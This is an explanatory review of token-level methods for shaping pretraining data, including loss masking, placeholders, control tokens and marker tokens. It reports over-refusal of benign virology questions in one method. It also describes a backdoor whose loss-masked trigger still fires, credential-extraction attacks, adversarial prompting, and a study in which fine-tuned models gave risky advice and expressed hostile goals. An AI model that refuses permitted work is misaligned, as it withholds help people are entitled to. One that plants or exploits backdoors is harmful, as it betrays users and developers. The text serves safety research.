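#### Getting labels for single tokens

Training a token classifier requires examples in which every token is labelled. Labelled documents are fairly easy to find or generate, but labelled tokens are not. In one study, the token labels came from a sparse autoencoder.

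Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. For example, one might be active on references to health and another on research about a particular drug.

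Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second classified each description as medical or not. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600 medical features.

They then labelled tokens in two steps. First, they flagged a token if at least two medical features were each four or more standard deviations above their average activity on it. Requiring two features guards against bad feature descriptions and against general features that are also active on biochemistry. Next, they flagged any token that was beside a flagged one and had any activity on at least one medical feature, and they repeated this until no new tokens were flagged.

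The spreading step is meant to catch whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" would pass the strict test. If "the" has a trace of medical activity in this context, the step labels it because it is next to "catheter", and may then label "insert" because it is next to "the". Without this step, the filter would leave "insert the" in place, and the model could still learn part of the procedure. The researchers chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain some errors.

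#### A cheaper classifier

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take far too much compute, so the researchers used the autoencoder to label only a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier's training set contained 8.2 million tokens from academic papers and web pages, half of them medical.

The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the deciding word may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model uses only the text before a token. Rathi and Radford trained two small models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to the activations of both. They preferred this to retraining the whole network because a probe is less likely to learn accidental patterns in imperfect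 labels.

Accuracy was measured by F1 score on web pages that the classifier had not seen. An existing general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812. The first pair of purpose-built models, with 61 million parameters each, scored 0.880. The final version used larger, 224-million-parameter models, drew half of its pretraining text from medical papers, and scored 0.894. Most of the gain came from using purpose-built models that read in both directions, and relatively little came from size.

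For comparison, the researchers built a document classifier on the same pair of models, and it scored 0.941. This doesn't show that document labels are more accurate, because the two classifiers were scored against different answers. The document classifier was compared with the judgements of a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the token classifier with the autoencoder's labels. The researchers knew that the autoencoder's labels had systematic faults, so a good classifier should disagree with some of them. A false positive also does less damage at the token level, because it removes one word instead of a whole document.

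Needing a suitable autoencoder could be an obstacle in other fields, especially if the autoencoder's features are too coarse to pick out the subject. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made a filter only slightly worse than their own.

#### Replacing the flagged tokens

They used the classifier to label the pretraining corpus and replaced each token it flagged as medical with the neutral placeholder. They accepted that this would make the remaining text less coherent because it kept every flagged token out of the model's input. They also trained models with loss masking and with document deletion.

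Replacing offending spans with a placeholder suppressed medical knowledge most. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document deletion.

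## The case for leaving the passage readable but untrained

A model that never reads medical words learns little medicine, which was Rathi and Radford's goal. A developer who filters insults may instead want a model that recognises an insult when a user types one but seldom writes one itself. Loss masking aims to produce this by letting the model read the offending span without training it to predict that span.

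Developers already train chat models in a similar way. After pretraining, they fine-tune a model on sample conversations and commonly compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to read a user's question without being trained to write one. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) traces the technique to Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Wang and colleagues apply it to pretraining and call it SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". They prefer it to filtering because filtering leaves a model badly prepared for toxic text, and to control tokens because anyone with the weights can tamper with the labels.

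### What the loss rewards

SLUNG gives each token a label $l_i$, which is 1 if a classifier flags the token and 0 otherwise, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Bigl[\, l_i\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + (1 - l_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Bigr].$$

For flagged tokens, the developer can set the function $f_\theta$ to zero, which gives loss masking, or to $\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\bigr)$, which gives unlikelihood loss. Unlikelihood loss grows as the model assigns more probability to the flagged token.

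Suppose a model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 after the words "Only an". The table shows the loss at that position and its derivative with respect to the score the model gives "idiot" before converting scores into probabilities. A negative derivative means training raises the score.

| Treatment of "idiot" | Loss | Derivative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.61 | −0.8 | Rises |
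| Loss masking | 0 | 0 | No change from this position |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.22 | 0.2 | Falls |

Under unlikelihood loss, the derivative equals the probability itself, so the penalty is largest for words to which the model gave a high probability. This makes false alarms harmful. If the filter wrongly flagged "washer" at the end of the post, and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the derivative would be 0.9 and training would make the right answer less likely, whereas loss masking would only skip the word.

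A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, uses the activations at each position to predict the next token. A mechanism called attention also lets later positions use those activations. The activations at "idiot" therefore help predict both the next token, "would", and the tokens after it. Because "would" is also in the offending span, no error trains them to predict it under loss masking.

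The activations in the masked span also inform later predictions. Suppose another user replies, "There is no need to insult people." A model can predict "insult" better if its activations at "idiot" represent that word as an insult. When it gives "insult" too little probability, the error flows back through attention to those activations and adjusts the parameters that produced them. After enough such corrections, the activations carry more information about the word's tone. The activations at "this", the last word of the span, directly predict "Turn", which the filter did not flag. The model therefore also learns how to continue after an insult, here by returning to the repair.

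How much a model learns this way depends on the text that follows the passage. "Turn off the water and fit a new washer" would be about as likely without the insult before it, so the original post teaches the model little about insults. The reply that objects to an insult teaches it more. Wang and colleagues write that the model "is forced to understand" the high-risk content. This claim is too strong for any single document, and it holds across a corpus only if harmless text often responds to offensive text.

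The network also uses the same parameters to read "idiot" and to compute the probability of writing it, so the formula doesn't guarantee that learning to read the word will leave that probability unchanged. Whether the two abilities separate in practice is an empirical question.

### An experiment with toxic Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues worked with OLMo 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. It was pretrained on *Dolma*, from which the developers had already cut toxic sentences, so its training data contained little toxic text. The researchers started from a checkpoint saved 1,020 steps before the end of training and repeated those steps, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed *Dolma*'s toxicity filter. These posts made up about 212 million of the roughly 4 billion tokens in those steps, or 5%.

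They then scored each sentence in the rejected posts with *Dolma*'s classifier. Sentences totaling 97 million tokens scored below 0.0001, so nearly half of the text was harmless. Another 81 million tokens were possibly toxic, and 34 million were in sentences that scored above 0.99. The researchers trained four new models, each three times with different data orders and posts, and compared them with the original. The last column of the table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen.

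| Model | Harmless sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Trained | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Trained | Trained | Trained | 17.41 |
| Loss masking | Trained | Read only | Read only | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood loss | Trained | Trained | Penalised | 17.91 |

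The researchers tested how toxic the models' writing was by giving them 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and scoring the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic service. To test how well the models understood toxicity, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. They trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer activations for 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 others. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

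Ordinary training on the toxic posts made the model write significantly more toxic text than any other model. The original model wrote the least, but toxic comments were hardest to identify from its activations. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so familiarity with Reddit can't explain the other models' gains. Both SLUNG models recognised toxic comments better than the model with ordinary training and wrote much less toxic text.

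Surprisingly, a model recognises toxic text better when it has had less training at predicting it. Unlikelihood loss may help because the model has to distinguish toxic words from others to avoid them. With loss masking, the activations inside a toxic sentence no longer have to predict the next toxic word, which may leave more room for general information such as tone. Both explanations are guesses. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it responds.

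The advantage persisted after instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, which improved recognition in every model. In smaller runs of one billion tokens, the researchers increased the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens, and recognition under loss masking kept improving. Toxic output rose too, though much less than under ordinary training, so loss masking did not fully separate recognizing toxic text from producing it. The classifier may have missed some toxic words, or seeing them in context may have made the model slightly more likely to produce them.

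None of the methods harmed prediction of *Dolma* text, where perplexity stayed between 10.82 and 10.83. On harmless Reddit text, unlikelihood loss gave a perplexity about 4% higher than training on the harmless sentences alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushes the model away from Reddit's style, including harmless text. They had limited the penalty to the definitely toxic sentences because applying it to the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. Loss masking did not have this problem, and the researchers recommend it where harmless and risky text come from the same source.

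These results cover only the end of one small model's training. Loss masking throughout pretraining would expose a model to far more toxic text. Wang and colleagues leave testing this, and testing resistance to jailbreaks, to future work.

### Learning about people without naming them

Wang and colleagues' second experiment separates reading from writing more sharply, because the flagged words are easy to identify. It uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so no model can know about them in advance. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers, flagged only the authors' names, and then asked the questions. The language model GPT-4o graded the responses.

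| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Loss masking on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model produced so many names because it copied them from the questions. The model trained with loss masking usually avoided them, though its loss did not directly penalise names. When asked what one author was known for, it began with "She" and gave the right genre.

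It could do this because the names remained in the context. In a training sentence about an author's genre, the name comes first and the model learns to predict the genre from it. Replacing the names with a neutral placeholder would have broken that link, leaving the model little way to learn which author wrote which books.

Loss masking still reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the drop may come from questions whose answer is a name, since these would count against a model that has stopped writing names. The grading is also somewhat rough, since the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements against their own on only 15 responses.

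Wang and colleagues intend the experiment as a stand-in for copyrighted material, which a developer may want a model to discuss without reproducing. The experiment is less encouraging for hazardous knowledge, where the developer would want to suppress the facts themselves, because a model can use a fact it has read to predict the unflagged sentences around it. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, loss masking suppressed the subject less than placeholder substitution did.

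### Using surprise to find private spans

Names and insults are fairly easy to flag, but a password or an account number can look like almost anything. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) propose finding such text with a reference model, a public language model that has never seen the private data. This model should predict ordinary code well and a random password poorly. Their method, developed at OpenAI, then applies loss masking to the spans that the reference model predicts poorly.

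It divides the text into short overlapping windows and calculates the reference model's average loss on each window $w$:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{j \in w} \log p_M(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Here $|w|$ is the number of tokens in the window and $p_M$ is the reference model's probability. The method selects every window whose average reaches a threshold. Suppose a line of code contains a six-token password, and the reference model's loss is 8 on each password token and 0.5 on every other token. With windows of four tokens and a threshold of 2, a window containing even one password token averages about 2.4, so the method selects it. If the developer masked the loss on every token in a selected window, the mask would also cover three harmless tokens on each side of the password.

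One refinement is to mask a token's loss only if the token lies in four selected windows. No token lies in more than four, so all of its windows must pass the threshold. In this example, only the six password tokens qualify. A second refinement is to also mask the loss on exact repeats of a selected span, because a filter can catch most of the private tokens in a corpus and still miss every copy of a particular password.

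#### Extracting the private values

The main test used synthetic code with 100 private values, such as usernames and recovery credentials. Tyagi and colleagues put each value into 100 of 11,250 sample chats and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on them. An attacker then received roughly the first three quarters of each value and had 128 attempts to recover the rest. The attack succeeded if any attempt came close enough. The researchers also pretrained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small on code documents that contained the same values.

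| Share of private values extracted | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 97% |
| Surprise Masking, intermediate threshold | 21% | 18% |
| Surprise Masking, strongest threshold | 2% | 2% |
| Loss masking on random tokens | 66–80% | Over 90% |

In fine-tuning, the rate fell from 66.3% to 2.3%. The random condition masked the loss on the same number of tokens, so the benefit came from choosing the right ones. An existing filter for personal data preserved the model's coding ability but did little to prevent extraction.

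Measuring what the model lost was harder because GPT-OSS-20B could already code well. The researchers therefore used tasks for a programming library released after the model's training data ended. The model solved none of them before fine-tuning, so any later success must have come from the sample chats. Surprise Masking preserved performance on these tasks while reducing extraction.

A further test used habits instead of secrets. Ten imaginary users each had a harmless quirk throughout their code, such as adding unnecessary parentheses. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model displayed a user's quirk in 23.6% of the test tasks. Surprise Masking reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1% from masking the loss on exactly the right tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deleting documents works badly for this general kind of tendency. The quirks were much simpler than toxicity, but the result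 shows that token-level loss masking can affect how a model writes as well as which facts it repeats.

#### The same spans as redactions

The method did worse when Tyagi and colleagues used it to remove text from a dataset, as a company might before publishing one. On CredData, a collection of code containing imitation credentials, surprise separated credentials from other text quite well (AUROC 0.90), but the best single threshold gave an F1 score of only 0.47.

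Such a gap can arise when credentials are rare. Suppose one character in a hundred belongs to a credential, and a threshold catches 80% of those characters and 10% of the others. In a file of 10,000 characters, the filter would flag 80 credential characters and 990 ordinary ones. A person who receives the redacted file loses all 990. A model trained with loss masking can still read them and only misses learning to predict them. Some of them may be gibberish, which is hard to predict, but the model would gain little from learning to write it.

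On PIIBench, which covers 82 types of personal information in ordinary text, the best version of Surprise Masking scored 0.29, against 0.79 for a classifier trained for the purpose. It did well at finding useless lines that an attacker inserted into programs, with an F1 score of 0.64 against 0.24 for a published method for that task, although the researchers had to reconstruct the test data.

Surprise measures unfamiliarity rather than harm. Insults are common on the web, and dangerous biology may be quite predictable to a reference model trained on scientific papers. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, surprise was no better than chance at separating fabricated citations from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. It reached only 0.53 at finding text that a written disclosure policy prohibited. The method therefore suits random secrets in code much better than the toxic and hazardous text that most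 pretraining filters target.

### What remains of a span the model has only read

Tyagi and colleagues state that their method offers no formal privacy guarantee, because a model may still learn about a loss-masked span through context. Kosireddy and Lucas tested how often a model would reproduce such a span. They added the same invented email signature, with an address and phone number, to 100 messages from the Enron email collection and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the result, with and without loss masking. When prompted with a sign-off and the invented name, the model trained without masking reproduced the signature in all 100 samples, while the model trained with masking never did. With an almost empty prompt, the rates were 47% and zero.

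Kosireddy and Lucas's second experiment shows that words a model reads but isn't trained to predict can still control what it writes. They used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a set response when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The trigger was three common words in an unusual order. They masked the loss on the trigger and trained normally on the response. The trigger then worked in 89% of samples, compared with 75% after ordinary training, though the difference may be partly chance. The model trained with masking never wrote the trigger unprompted, while the model with ordinary training did so in 6% of samples.

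This result is useful to an owner who wants to put a secret mark in a model, but it shows a risk for developers who filter text from strangers. If a filter flagged an attacker's trigger but missed the response, loss masking would leave the backdoor working and make it harder to find by searching the model's output. Replacing the trigger with a placeholder would keep the model from seeing it.

Kosireddy and Lucas then examined the model's internals in *Loss Masking Under the Hood*, presented at the privacy workshop PrivateNLP in July 2026. Yuan and colleagues briefly summarise the paper as finding that the masked identity remains encoded in the model's activations. How worrying this is depends on when the encoding appears. Wang and colleagues want the activations to represent a name while the model is reading it. But if the activations revealed the name when it was absent from the prompt,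 that would mean the model had stored it, and a probe or further training might then recover it.

Some evidence suggests that reading a secret creates little pressure to store it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write replies that each ended in an invented code. When the input displayed the code, the models barely memorised it, even after extensive repetition, because they could copy it. When the input hid the code, the models had to recall it, and they could memorise it after very few repetitions.

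If a page gives a phone number twice and the filter catches only the first mention, loss masking leaves that mention readable, so the model can predict the second by copying. Placeholder substitution removes the first mention, so the model has to learn the second from the surrounding text, which is the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues saw strong memorisation. Loss masking may therefore be safer for repeated private data, if results from fine-tuning carry over to pretraining.

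*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also found that loss masking protected text, though in a different setting. An attack designed to recover users' queries from a fine-tuned model failed once the queries no longer counted towards the loss. But Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low extraction in one test is weak evidence of low risk in another. In their attacks, Kosireddy and Lucas gave the model the start of a signature or almost nothing, and Tyagi and colleagues supplied most of a secret. Neither attack involved further training, which is the main threat to a model whose weights are public.

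### When the text itself misleads

Yuan and colleagues raise a different objection. Loss masking stops a model from being trained to predict a token, but the token stays in the context for later predictions, and the harm may come from there. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with wrong words that fitted the preceding text. In one example, "lead" is the wrong word in "My Tasks will lead you to the tasks". They then gave each method the exact positions of the wrong words, so imperfect detection could not affect the result.

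The measure of success was how much of the damage a method undid. If the corruption raises the loss on clean text from 3.0 to 3.2 and a method brings it back to 3.1, the method recovers 50%. Loss masking recovered −13% in GPT-2 and −0.3% in SmolLM2, a more recent small model, so it did slightly worse than doing nothing. One drawback was that it removed about a tenth of all prediction targets.

The alternative was a flag in the input. Yuan and colleagues took the numbers that represent each token on input, $e(z_i)$ for the token $z_i$, and added a second learned list that marked the token as reliable or unreliable:

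$$h_i = e(z_i) + s\, r_{m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a wrong word and 0 otherwise, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two learned marks, and $s$ sets their strength. The model predicts each token before reading it, so the flag on "lead" affects only later predictions, where the model can now give the word less weight. Although the models still trained on the wrong words, the flag undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2.

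This is strong evidence that loss masking can't repair misleading context, but weaker evidence about offensive text. An insult is usually something the author really wrote, and the next sentence was written to follow it, so a model that reads an insult and then an objection to it learns something true about how people respond. The wrong words in the experiment had no such connection to what came next. A model that read "lead" therefore learned a false lesson about which words precede "you to the tasks".

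Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the distinction. They chose replacement words that either suited or didn't suit the text that followed. Making a replacement easier to predict slightly reduced its damage as context when it suited the later text, but doing so increased the damage when it didn't. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used real toxic sentences, leaving them readable did not measurably harm prediction of harmless Reddit text. Perplexity was 17.14 with the toxic sentences and 17.19 without them.

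The goals also differ. Yuan and colleagues wanted to restore a model's ability to predict clean text, while developers mask the loss on toxic text mainly to keep the model from writing it. Yuan and colleagues' flag would not achieve that by itself, because the model still learns to predict the flagged words.

Their objection applies more directly to unwanted text that has little to do with its surroundings, such as spam pasted into a page, or that misstates facts that later sentences rely on. A developer who expects such text could both flag the offending span and mask its loss. The flag would help the model discount the span when predicting later text, and the mask would avoid training the model to write it.

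## The case for keeping the text and labelling it

A control token is also a flag in the input, but it comes before the unwanted sentence, so it affects how the model predicts that sentence. The developer keeps all the text and trains the model to predict all of it. Supporters argue that the developer can steer the model away from insults by supplying the right label, without losing anything the model could learn from the text.

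Korbak and colleagues give several reasons for keeping unwanted text. Good training text is already scarce, and earlier work had found that filtering out everything undesirable made models much less capable. Less varied data can also make a model less robust and amplify its social biases. They are also doubtful about training on everything and correcting the model afterwards, because large models are slow to forget what they have learned.

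### How a label steers the model

Korbak and colleagues call their method conditional training. Once each sentence has its GOOD or BAD label, training proceeds as usual on the lengthened text. Let $x^i$ be the $i$-th sentence, $c^i$ its label, and $h^i$ everything before that label. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\log p_\theta(c^i \mid h^i) + \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c^i, h^i)\bigr].$$

The first term trains the model to predict when an offensive sentence is likely to come next, and the second trains it to predict what sentences of each kind look like. When the model is in use, the developer overrides the first prediction by writing the label GOOD, and the model generates a sentence of that kind.

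Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula that shows why this matters. A model trained without labels has to work out from the preceding text what kind of passage it is in. Let $q$ be the chance, judging by that text, that the passage is offensive. The model's probability for a word $w$ is then a weighted average of its probabilities in the two kinds of passage:

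$$P(w) = q\,P_{\text{bad}}(w) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{good}}(w).$$

Suppose that after "Only an", the word "idiot" has a probability of 0.002 in inoffensive sentences and 0.4 in offensive ones. If the earlier text suggests a 10% chance, $q$, that this sentence is offensive, the model gives "idiot" a probability of about 0.04. In a thread full of insults, $q$ might be 70%, which raises the probability to 0.28. Whoever writes the earlier text therefore controls $q$. With a GOOD label, the model doesn't have to infer whether the sentence is offensive, so the probability of "idiot" is 0.002 in both cases.

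In practice, the 0.002 also depends on the preceding text, so a hostile thread may still raise it. If the classifier mistakenly gives some insults a good score, the model also learns to write those insults after GOOD.

Earlier researchers had usually put one label at the start of a document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better. A single label for the post about the dripping tap might mark two harmless sentences about washers as BAD.

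### Three tests on a small model

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They used three tasks to compare conditional training with ordinary training, document deletion, unlikelihood loss and two methods that give better-scoring sentences more weight in the loss.

| Task | Training text | What made a sentence or line score badly | Least unwanted output |
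|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability of toxicity from an automatic classifier | Control tokens |
| Avoid personal data | The same collection | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character | Control tokens |
| Follow the standard style guide for Python code | 1.5 million Python files | Style violations per character | Document deletion |

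For each model, the researchers generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with control tokens, about a thirteenth as much. The scores for control tokens and for document deletion were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further. The same program labelled the training text and graded the output, so a model could score well by avoiding only the kinds of insult that the program detects.

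To estimate general capability, the researchers measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Document deletion did well at reducing unwanted output, but by this measure it reduced capability more than any other method on personal data and code. Models trained this way also had to make several passes over the remaining documents, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. Control tokens offered the best trade-off for toxicity. For personal data and code, no method beat them on both unwanted output and capability.

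The claim that labelling loses nothing held up well for ordinary language. Models trained with control tokens were slightly more accurate than ordinarily trained models at predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, they came closest to the ordinary models' scores, though their output was somewhat less varied. The claim failed for code, where conditional training did worse than ordinary training on programming problems and no better than deletion.

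The researchers also tested the models with adversarial prompts, which another language model, InstructGPT, wrote to draw out offensive replies, personal data or badly styled code. In each of ten rounds, the researchers gave InstructGPT four earlier prompts, chosen to favour the most successful, and it wrote twenty more. After the last round, the models with control tokens still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data. But models trained with unlikelihood loss resisted the attacks better on toxicity, and every method's scores worsened from round to round without levelling off.

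Finally, the researchers tested the effect of timing by introducing the labels to some models partway through ordinary training. On personal data, the unwanted-output score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Under attack, a model that had labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a model given them late had after one. These results support labelling the pretraining corpus rather than saving the labels for fine-tuning.

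### Labels in larger models

Labelling a whole corpus means running a classifier over all of it, but labelling part of it may be enough. Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2 (2023), whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, labelled only unsafe passages when training models with 1.7 billion parameters, and used no GOOD token for safe ones. They inserted a warning tag at random positions throughout each passage their classifiers judged unsafe, with the tags amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

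Because the model learns to predict the tag, the probability it gives the tag also serves as a built-in measure of how likely the text is to be unsafe. A well-trained model should give the tag a probability of around 0.05 at any position in text that is certainly unsafe, and close to zero in safe text. If the model estimates a 40% chance that the text is unsafe, the probability should be about 0.02.

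Maini and colleagues use this in Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The safe version first discards the half of the extended candidates most likely to have the tag as their next token, then keeps the most probable of the rest. The cut-off is relative, so if every candidate is harmful, the search still chooses from the less harmful half.

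The main test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training. An ordinary model complied 38.8% of the time. Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful pages as educational text and added examples of refusals and moral lessons, which lowered the rate to 20.0%. Adding the tags and the search lowered it to 8.4%. When they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so here too early labels worked better than late ones.

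Labels can also be useful when nobody has judged the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left the domains out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without the domains scored 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The labels seem to have made the model learn faster, although Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

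The domain also works as a steering label. When Gao and colleagues started the model's output with Wikipedia's domain, the output was several times less toxic than without a label. Labelling a corpus by domain takes much less compute than running a toxicity classifier, but it is cruder, because Wikipedia's label also brings in Wikipedia's style. A developer might want a polite model that doesn't write like an encyclopedia.

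The unlabelled final stage was essential. A model trained with domain labels throughout, then tested without them, averaged only 50.3% because it had come to depend on a label that ordinary users don't supply.

### Marking hazardous sentences

A developer doesn't want the model to write insults at all. Hazardous knowledge is harder to treat this way, because the model should still discuss the harmless science around it. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it is withholding. Their method, Token Inoculation, marks hazardous sentences with a single new token and later trains the model to answer dangerous questions only after that token.

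They began with finished chat models rather than training from scratch. To find hazardous sentences in a collection of biology papers, they gathered one set of sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and another with clinical terms such as "patient". A separate program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two sets' averages gave a direction from clinical to laboratory language. They added the token to sentences whose numbers lay far enough along this direction, which was 40.5% of sentences at the chosen threshold.

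The score reflects vocabulary more than danger. In a paper on Epstein-Barr virus, for example, it marked 7 of 18 sentences, including one listing the immune cells that control the infection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a rough heuristic.

The models were then pretrained further on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 encyclopedia articles. After that, they were fine-tuned on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token just before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions with no token and a refusal, and about 7,000 harmless examples. The token is absent in ordinary use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

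The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The first two columns use multiple-choice questions, and the MMLU figure covers only the benchmark's biology, virology and non-technical subjects. The last two columns use open-ended versions of the questions, for which Lee and colleagues trained separate versions of the two refusing models. RMU is a method intended to make an already trained model unlearn a subject.

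| Model | Hazard questions correct | MMLU subjects correct | Hazard questions refused | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% |

Refusal training alone used the same refusals and harmless examples, but no tokens or hazardous answers. It suppressed hazardous answers most but greatly reduced general knowledge, and its results varied widely between runs. Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original MMLU score. It reduced over-refusal but didn't eliminate it, still refusing nearly a third of the supposedly harmless open-ended virology questions. RMU hardly refused anything and mostly gave wrong answers. Three language models judged that 13.8% of RMU's replies to hazard questions contained usable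 dangerous detail, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone.

The marks in the biology papers helped considerably. Without them, the model still answered 36.9% of the hazard questions correctly after the same fine-tuning. The method was less successful on some other models. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, still answered 30.2% of the hazard questions correctly, and its MMLU score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

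#### Does knowing the answer sharpen the refusal?

Lee and colleagues tested their central claim by corrupting the hazardous answers used in fine-tuning. They varied the share of correct answers from 30% to 100% in five steps, with five runs at each step. They then measured how selective the refusals were:

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of benign questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}.$$

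A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of benign ones has a selectivity score of 0.75, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Across 24 runs, selectivity rose with the number of hazard questions the model could answer when given the token (rank correlation 0.54).

This is decent evidence for the claim but not conclusive. Lee and colleagues assigned the share of correct answers at random, but they calculated the correlation from how much each model ended up knowing, which may depend on other things that also affect refusals. In a smaller experiment with longer answers, they report a correlation of 0.68 with what the model knew and 0.52 with the share they had assigned. Wrong answers might also make it harder for the model to learn what the token means, regardless of what it knows about biology. All these models had already learned the subject during their original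 pretraining, so the experiment can't show how a model would refuse if it had never read the material.

### A marker the model never writes

A label can also mark bad behaviour instead of dangerous facts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) considers the case of a developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that mixes useful habits with harmful ones. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher, also led *Deep Ignorance*.

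Their marker was a new token that named a "quarantine" mode. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents showed AI systems giving dangerous advice or deceiving people in quarantine mode and explained that the same systems behave well elsewhere. After basic chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice. They put the marker in the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, during this fine-tuning. They then tested the model without the marker.

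Fine-tuning a model on bad advice often makes it misbehave more widely, such as by expressing hostile goals. The table shows how often each model gave risky advice and how often it misbehaved in other ways. The first row shows a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without midtraining.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |
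| Midtrained, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained, "quarantine mode" in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

Midtraining more than halved both kinds of misbehaviour under a plain prompt, and the model kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But much of the bad behaviour returned under the last three prompts, which use ordinary words with a similar meaning instead of the marker. The documents had tied the behaviour to the idea of a special mode as well as to the marker. The researchers had hoped to avoid this by using a brand-new token, since it has no associations except the ones they give it.

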